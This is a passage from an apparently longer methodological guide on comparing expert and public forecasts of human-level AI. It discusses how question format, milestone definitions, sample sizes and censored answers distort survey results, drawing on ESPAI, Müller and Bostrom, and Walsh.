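The adjustment assumes that the borrowed experiment compared the same two formats, including the dates offered. If the club saw dates as close as those in the 2019 milestone questions, which reversed the usual effect, the range should extend below 1. The adjustment also assumes that the effect is proportional, lengthening a 60-year wait by the same factor as a 20-year wait, and that it carries over to a different milestone and year. The assumption with the least evidence is that the effect is about as strong in the club as it was among the AI researchers in the experiment.

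If the questionnaires differ in two ways, the analyst needs two ratios and has to assume that they can be multiplied. That assumption may be wrong, because the effect of naming years could be smaller for a question about occupations than for one about tasks.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance, while the date from the 2016 ESPAI was 2061. Part of this 21-year gap may come from the format, because Müller and Bostrom asked everyone to name years, whereas ESPAI asked half of its respondents for probabilities.

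The first adjustment is for how the analysts combined the answers. The 2061 figure comes from averaging individual curves. *Forecasting AI Progress* reanalysed the same 2016 data using the medians of the fitted parameters, which is closer to Müller and Bostrom's method, and got 2058, a wait of 42 years.

The next adjustment, for format, should be smaller than the full effect because half of ESPAI's respondents had already named years. In 2023 the two halves gave waits of 17 and 34 years, and the pooled forecast was 24 years, their geometric mean. If the same relationship held in 2016, the year-naming half's wait was the pooled wait multiplied by the square root of 0.71, or 0.84. That gives about 35 years, or 2051. Repeating the calculation with both ends of the 2016 interval gives a range from 2046 to 2058.

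Correcting for format reduces the gap from 21 years to 11, with a range of 6 to 18. The remaining gap could reflect differences between the respondents, the roughly four years between the surveys, or Müller and Bostrom's much easier milestone. Neither survey randomised the milestone's definition, so there is no ratio to adjust for that difference.

There is also a reason to doubt the 35-year figure. The 27 researchers who named years in 2016 and answered again in 2019 had a 2016 median of 47 years. That would put the date at 2063 and not narrow the gap. This is a small sample, and the recontacted group included fewer people who had studied in Asia, a group that tends to give earlier dates. But their answers are direct evidence, while the 35-year figure is an inference. An analyst with access to the full 2016 data would do better to use the median of everyone who named years instead of the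 adjustment.

Adjusting for format doesn't work for the extinction question. Dividing the AI researchers' 5% by 750,000, the factor by which the college graduates' median fell, gives 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, but expect expertise and quantitative training to reduce it. They also infer that seeing more examples of risks would be unlikely to make people give radically lower numbers, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher ones. That inference is weak, since all of those respondents gave percentages, and people who already worry about AI are likely to spend more time thinking about it. Without a measurement on researchers, the format ratio could be anywhere between 1 and 750,000, and a sensitivity range that wide can't support any claim about how researchers compare with a group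 that answered in odds.

### Public predictions in mixed forms

People were publishing dates for human-level AI long before anyone surveyed them systematically. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites AI Impacts' count of around 1,300 public predictions as of 2018, "of varying levels of quality". Many are remarks in books, articles and interviews, where forecasters chose the form of their own predictions.

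Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used an earlier collection of this kind in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They reduced each of its 95 predictions about timing to a single year, their estimate of the speaker's median date for human-level AI. Many of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the speaker made the prediction. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

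A remark lacks most of the information needed to convert it to a median. Someone whose beliefs follow the gamma curve fitted above could truthfully say that human-level AI "might come within 5 years", that it is "as likely as not within 20", or that it will "very probably be here within 53", since those are her 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Anyone coding her remark has to guess which probability she meant. Treating her 10% date as a median understates her median wait by a factor of four, and treating her 90% date as a median overstates it by a factor of more than two and a half. Both errors are larger than the format effect in any ESPAI round.

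These errors would cancel out in a comparison between groups only if experts and non-experts favoured the same kinds of statement, and they may not. A researcher protecting a reputation might say "not before 2050", while a journalist says "by 2050". Both remarks go into the data as 2050, although the researcher probably expects a much later date. An experimenter can assign survey formats at random, but these speakers chose how to phrase their predictions, possibly for reasons connected with their expertise. An effect measured in a randomised experiment therefore can't correct for that choice.

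AI Impacts later recoded the collection with two years for each prediction, roughly the last year in which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI improbable and the first in which they seemed to think it probable. For a statement like "not before 2050", the coder records only the first of these years, as a bound, and doesn't have to invent a median.

The comparison between experts and non-experts had a more basic fault, which Katja Grace described in a 2016 blog post for AI Impacts. The public dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had relied on a column labeled "expert authority", one of several that described how the speaker had arrived at the prediction. The label apparently covered both experts trusting their own intuition and non-experts relying on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computing power would have counted as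 a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

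## Designing a comparison that format cannot distort

An analyst who is still planning a survey can give each group the other group's question, which is impossible once the survey has closed. This controls for differences in format, but it doesn't help if the groups have different milestones in mind, so the analyst needs to define the milestone first.

### One definition and one rule for deciding

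Every group should read the same written definition, including any examples, because forecasts depend on which milestone respondents have in mind. Müller and Bostrom report that the 21 respondents to a survey at a 2009 AGI conference gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. If a survey asks only about "human-level AI", one group may picture the school exam and another Nobel-level research, and their answers could differ by 15 years even if they agree on when each milestone will arrive.

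The milestone's name and definition matter too. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" because people associate terms like "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" with particular groups and opinions. Their definition required it to match a "typical human" in most professions, but one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in. A few occupations employ a large share of workers, so machines could satisfy the second reading long before the first. Listing the occupations and stating how many of them machines must match would remove this ambiguity.

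The organisers should also write down who will decide whether the milestone has happened, what evidence they will accept and which date they will record. It is best to record the date a system first met the definition rather than the date the judges agreed that it had, so that forecasters don't have to allow for delays in judging.

### Testing the wording in every group

Think-aloud tests like the ones AI Impacts ran can show whether people understand the definition. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues interviewed AI researchers and students. That suits a survey of researchers, but comparing researchers with the public also requires interviews with members of the public.

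A few interviews will usually catch a common misreading. If 20% of a group misreads a question, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including someone who does (1 − 0.8^10). But if 20% of the public and only 2% of researchers misread it, ten interviews with researchers have an 18% chance of including one who does.

An interviewer can check whether people understand the question by having them describe a machine that would only just meet the definition, or explain what they mean by the number they wrote. This works better than asking whether they understand, because people who have misunderstood the question will say yes. The interviewer should also watch how they use the answer box. In 2023, some ESPAI respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033, where the survey asked for a number of years. The team could correct those answers by subtracting 2023, but it could not have spotted someone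 who typed "35" and meant 2035.

If interviews in one group lead to a change of wording, every group needs the new wording and a fresh round of interviews. If the survey must also remain comparable with an older one, the organisers can run the old and new versions side by side, as Grace and colleagues did in 2023 for a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The new version added an example about reducing bias in AI models. Among 1,329 respondents, the two versions produced no significant difference (p = 0.56), so the team combined the answers. The respondents were all researchers, however, and the example might have affected another group's answers.

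Interviews can't show how common a misreading is in the full sample. Anchoring vignettes, placed after the forecast, can estimate that.

### Giving everyone the same form

The simplest design gives every group the same format. The comparison is then between people who saw the same question, and it uses the whole sample. XPT did this with percentages. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether the gap between groups would remain if the format changed.

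Müller and Bostrom used one online form for four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013:

| Group | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| Most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |

The difference in their medians, 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited authors, could be due to chance but not to format. If their answers were as spread out as those of ESPAI's researchers, groups of 72 and 29 would be large enough to reliably show a difference only if one group's median wait were at least about 1.8 times the other's. Counted from 2012, the longer wait was less than 1.4 times the shorter. The groups differed more clearly on the chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching HLMI, with a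 median of 90% for the AGI group and 50% for the most-cited authors.

The four groups also overlapped. People in more than one group received a single invitation, but Müller and Bostrom counted their response in each group, which makes the groups look more alike.

Groups that receive the same questionnaire can still react differently to the invitation. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that two of their groups attended, so those people knew who was asking. Their letter to the most-cited authors named Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If people who share his view refuse more often in one group than in another, the comparison is distorted even though the questionnaire is identical. ESPAI's invitations, by contrast, describe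 the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) compares experts with non-experts who filled in the same questionnaire in early 2017. The respondents were 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website. First they judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. Then they chose dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, using Müller and Bostrom's definition. The medians were:

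| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The AI experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 44 years, while the non-experts gave it the same chance within 22. All the groups had the same definition, preceding questions and answer options, so this is much better evidence of a real difference between what experts and the public expect than a comparison between two unrelated surveys would be.

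Two weaknesses remain. Unlike the AI and robotics experts, the non-experts reached the survey through an article that reported an AI system's recent win over top poker players and then discussed a well-known study of jobs at risk of automation. They may therefore have had an unusually vivid idea of fast progress when they answered. They were also self-selected and well educated, and 85% had a degree. Walsh (2017), in the preprint of the same title, adds that he sent questionnaires to robotics experts until at least 100 had replied. He gives no response rate for any group.

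The other weakness is the list of options: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 and never. Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between dates. The experts' 90% dates of 2109 and 2118 are later than the last year on the list, so they must depend on an assumption about what "after 2100" means. The answers show only that the median expert's date was after 2100. The 50% result is more secure because the non-experts' median lies between 2030 and 2040 and the AI experts' between 2050 and 2075, so the gap is at least ten years wherever the medians fall in those ranges.

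A coarser list of answers can hide a gap between groups. Walsh describes a 2016 survey in which Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive. They could answer within 10 years, in 10–25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose more than 25 years. A group that expected it in 30 years would have given the same answer as one that expected it in 300.

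Walsh's results also show the risk of looking for a matching survey afterwards. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues called his HLMI question "almost identical" to theirs. They took the similar dates, 2057 from their machine-learning researchers and 2061 from his AI experts, as a sign that expert views were robust. But Walsh asked when machines could do *most* professions at least as well as a *typical* person, while the ESPAI question was about machines doing *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Walsh's experts gave a slightly later date for a much easier milestone, so the two groups may disagree a good deal.

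### Assigning formats at random within each group

In the second design, the survey software gives half of each group one format and half the other. An analyst can measure the gap between the two groups in each format, the effect of format on each group, and the interaction between group and format. The drawback is that only half of each group answers in any one format.

The software should assign the two formats in equal numbers within each group. If it instead tossed a coin for each of 60 superforecasters, the split would be 35 to 25 or more uneven about a quarter of the time.

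In 2023, ESPAI randomly assigned each respondent one of two question formats, with equal probability. About half of the researchers who had studied in Asia therefore named years, as did about half of those who had studied elsewhere. Because the two groups' forecasts contained nearly the same mix of formats, a format effect that was the same for everyone can't explain why the group that had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner.

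Chance can still leave the mixtures slightly unequal, but the effect is small. In 2016 the regional forecasts were 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America, a ratio of about 2.5. If 80 people from Asia and 65 from North America answered, as the survey's totals roughly imply, the share naming years would differ between the regions by more than 17 percentage points only about one time in twenty. Since naming years shortened the wait by 29% that year, a 17-point imbalance would change the ratio between the regions by about 6%.

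The regression in the 2016 paper includes both region and format, so it corrects for any such imbalance. Its coefficient for North America is 1.05, which means that people who had studied there gave waits e^1.05, or 2.9, times as long as people who had studied in Asia. The published standard error implies a 95% interval for this ratio from 1.9 to 4.3. The regression has no interaction term, so 2.9 is an average across the two formats, and the ratio might be larger in one than in the other.

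Randomly assigning question formats doesn't make the groups alike in other ways. Researchers weren't randomly assigned to universities in Asia, so their answers may reflect their age, their field or who chose to reply. In 2023, people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher.

The two formats should also be alike apart from the feature under study. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both fixed-year and fixed-probability questions to survey AI researchers and the public about when AI systems will have subjective experience. When naming years, both groups gave a median of 2030 for a 10% chance. That format had no "never" option, and the paper warns that this may have made the dates too early. If more of the public than the researchers wanted that option, its absence would also produce an interaction between group and format unrelated to the difference between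 naming years and giving probabilities. The survey included a separate question about the probability that AI would never have such experiences. Putting that question before both formats would solve the problem.

### Giving each person both formats

In the third design, everyone answers in both formats, in random order. Comparing each person's two answers keeps differences of opinion between people from obscuring the effect of the format. Only this design can reveal whether individuals contradict themselves.

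The risk is *carry-over*, where the first answer influences the second. Someone who has just written "20 years" for a 50% chance may realize that she should write 50% when the next question asks about 20 years.

Random order doesn't cure carry-over. Suppose a group would give a wait of 20 years when naming years and 40 when giving probabilities. Suppose also that people move their second answer halfway (on a ratio scale) towards their first:

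| Order | Wait when naming years | Wait when giving probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Years first | 20 | 28 |
| Probabilities first | 28 | 40 |

In both orders, the second format appears to change the wait by a factor of 1.4, although the true factor is 2. Averaging over the orders doesn't correct this, because people make their answers more similar in both.

Carry-over can also produce a false interaction. If superforecasters notice that the two questions are connected and make their answers match, while members of the public treat the questions as unrelated, the format will seem to have no effect on superforecasters and a twofold effect on the public. But the format might have affected both groups equally if each person had seen only one question.

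Using only the first answers solves both problems. Nobody has seen the second question when they answer the first, so this is equivalent to the random-assignment design. In the table, the first answers are 20 and 40, which gives the right factor. Comparing the answers to one format when it came first (20) and second (28) also shows how strong the carry-over was. An organiser who can recruit enough people for random assignment should therefore do so, and add the other format at the end. Respondents can then look at both answers and say which they stand by, although their choice won't show which format is more accurate.

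A panel surveyed repeatedly, such as LEAP, could also ask half of each group for years in one wave and probabilities in the next, and do the reverse with the other half. After several months, few people will remember their earlier answers. Their opinions about AI may have changed by then, but because the two halves answer in opposite orders, a general change won't be mistaken for a format effect.

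### How many people to ask

The number of people needed depends on how much individuals disagree. Among ESPAI respondents who named years in 2023, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years. The natural logarithms of 7 and 50 differ by 1.97. In a normal distribution the middle 70% spans 2.07 standard deviations, so the standard deviation σ is 1.97 / 2.07, or about 0.95 in log years.

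Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people in each of the four cells is

*n* = *k* σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log *R*)²,

where *R* is the ratio they want to detect and *k* depends on the comparison. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

For an interaction, the analyst subtracts one difference between cells from another. All four cell averages contribute their full random error, so *k* is 4. For a twofold interaction, log *R* is 0.693, and

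*n* = 4 × 0.9025 × 7.85 / 0.480 = 59.

For a group difference averaged over the two formats, each cell counts for only half as much. Halving an error divides its variance by four, so *k* is 1 and the answer is 15. For a group difference within a single format, *k* is 2. The table also gives the numbers for a smaller effect:

| To detect | People per cell for a ratio of 2 | People per cell for a ratio of 1.5 |
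|---|---|---|
| A group difference averaged over formats | 15 | 44 |
| A group difference within one format | 30 | 87 |
| An interaction | 59 | 173 |

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a group difference of the same size. A survey with 15 people per cell has an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between the groups but only a 29% chance of detecting a twofold interaction. If such a survey finds no interaction, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

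Detecting a twofold interaction would take 236 usable answers in total. At ESPAI's 2023 response rate of 15%, that means nearly 1,600 invitations. Both numbers are minimums, because they assume that everyone gives an exact date and that answers vary as much within every group as they do among AI researchers.

A small group limits how small an interaction a study can detect, however large the other group is. If LEAP split its 60 superforecasters into 30 per format and had 150 experts in each format, it could reliably detect only an interaction of about 2.1 or more. An unlimited number of experts would lower that threshold only to 2.0.

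Asking each person in both formats requires far fewer people if their two answers are closely correlated. If the correlation is ρ, a twofold interaction requires 59(1 − ρ) people per group. A correlation of 0.7 would require 18 per group, or 36 in total instead of 236. That 0.7 is hypothetical, because each ESPAI respondent saw only one format and the survey therefore can't provide an estimate. Even with no correlation, the design requires 59 per group, so LEAP has just enough superforecasters, provided that answering in one format doesn't distort people's answers in the other.

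### Analysing the answers

The analyst should first compare the groups within each format, because this requires no conversion and no assumption about how the format affects anyone. If the engineers expect the milestone sooner than the forecasting club does in both formats, the order of the groups doesn't depend on which of the two formats is used.

If the gaps are similar, the analyst can average them, giving each format equal weight. Pooling all the answers instead can distort the comparison if the groups have different shares of each format. Suppose 60% of the engineers' usable answers are years, compared with 40% of the club's, perhaps because more engineers gave impossible probabilities. If the probability format doubles the apparent wait, pooling would make the club's wait look about 15% longer relative to the engineers' than it should. If the gaps clearly differ, the report should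 give both, because an average would describe neither.

#### Choosing the scale in advance

The choice of scale can even reverse an interaction, as the 2016 ESPAI results for two regions show. The waits are in years until a 50% chance:

| | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 44 | 2.5 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Added by asking about occupations | 74 | 95 | | |
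| Multiplied by asking about occupations | 3.5 | 2.3 | | |

In years, asking about occupations instead of tasks affected the North American group more, adding 95 years compared with 74. In ratios it affected the Asian group more, multiplying the wait by 3.5 compared with 2.3. An analyst who could choose the scale after seeing these figures could support either conclusion. (Only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, so neither interaction is well established.)

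Organisers should choose the scale for a comparison before they collect any answers. For a question about when a milestone will arrive, the logarithm of the number of years works well, because changing the format has tended to multiply the forecast wait. If readers care about a deadline, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, probability is the natural scale. For very small risks, the logarithm of the odds is better, because one in a thousand and one in a million look almost the same in percentage points. Grace and colleagues registered the analysis of their 2023 survey in advance, which lets readers check that choices like this came before the results.

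#### Answers that never reach 50%

A respondent to a fixed-year question might give HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 30% within 40. Her 50% date is more than 40 years away, but we can't tell from her answers how much more. Statisticians call such an answer *censored*. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

Leaving out people whose 50% dates are known only to be later than some cutoff makes a group look too optimistic. Suppose six people in a group of ten have 50% dates of 12, 15, 18, 25, 30 and 35 years, and the other four have dates somewhere beyond 40. The median of all ten is 32.5 years, wherever those four dates fall, but the median of the six known dates is 21.5. A group with more sceptics would lose more members and might end up looking like the more optimistic one. If more than half of a group's dates are beyond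 40 years, the analyst should report the median as "more than 40 years" instead of extending a fitted curve to estimate it.

Answers of "never" should be handled the same way when people name years. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 of the 170 responses (16.5%) were "never" for a 90% chance, and the averages excluded them. If the medians also excluded them, the published median of 2075 is too early, because the middle of all 170 responses is at about the 60th percentile of the 142 that gave a date.

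Replacing "never" with a huge number can distort a comparison just as much. ESPAI used 100 million years, which made no difference to its combined curves. But in an average of log years, if one of a cell's 59 respondents answered "never" and the rest answered 20 years, the same substitution would lengthen the cell's typical wait by 30%.

A regression can use every answer without inventing dates. Assume that log *T*, where *T* is the wait until a 50% chance, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean *m* that depends on the person's group, format and the combination of the two. Someone who names 20 years contributes the height of that distribution at log 20. Someone who gives 30% within 20 years and 60% within 40 must reach 50% somewhere between, and contributes the probability of that interval,

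Φ((log 40 − *m*)/σ) − Φ((log 20 − *m*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The respondent who was still at 30% after 40 years contributes 1 − Φ((log 40 − *m*)/σ). Standard software for survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, finds the values that fit all these contributions best. The interaction is then the coefficient for the combination of group and format, as in an ordinary regression.

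Intervals contain less information than exact dates, so a survey that relies on them needs more than 59 people per cell. Choosing later dates for the fixed-year question would leave fewer people censored, but the choice of dates influences the answers. Researchers can use interviews before the main survey to check whether most people's probabilities reach 50% within the dates offered.

### What the report must disclose

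Readers can check a comparison only if they can see what each group saw. The report should include:

- the invitation and the full questionnaire for every group, in order, with the examples, the answer options and the limits of each answer box;
- how many people in each group the organisers invited, how many answered in each format, and how the software assigned the formats;
- the median and the middle half of the answers in each cell, before any curve fitting;
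- how many answers the analysts changed, removed or treated as censored, in each cell;
- how they combined individual answers, which scale they used, and whether they chose it before seeing the results;
- the anonymised answers.

Müller and Bostrom published their questionnaire and put the raw answers online. The ESPAI team published anonymised answers and the number of people who saw each question. Walsh's preprint is less complete. It reports 548 responses from non-experts but bases their occupation figures on 473, and it does not explain why the other 75 were left out.

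The middle half of each group's forecasts matters because the gap between medians can be small compared with the disagreement inside each group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the middle half of LEAP's experts gave probabilities from 30% to 81% that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

A summary of the results needn't be long. With invented numbers for the engineers and the forecasting club, it could read:

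> We asked 120 engineers and 120 club members when the milestone would have a 50% chance of having happened. Half of each group, chosen at random, named a year, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years. Among those who named a year, the median wait was 12 years for engineers and 18 for the club. Among those who gave probabilities, it was 24 years for engineers and 36 for the club. The club's wait was 1.5 times the engineers' in both formats (95% interval for the average, 1.2 to 1.9). We found no interaction between group and format, but the ratio in one format could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 times the ratio in the other.
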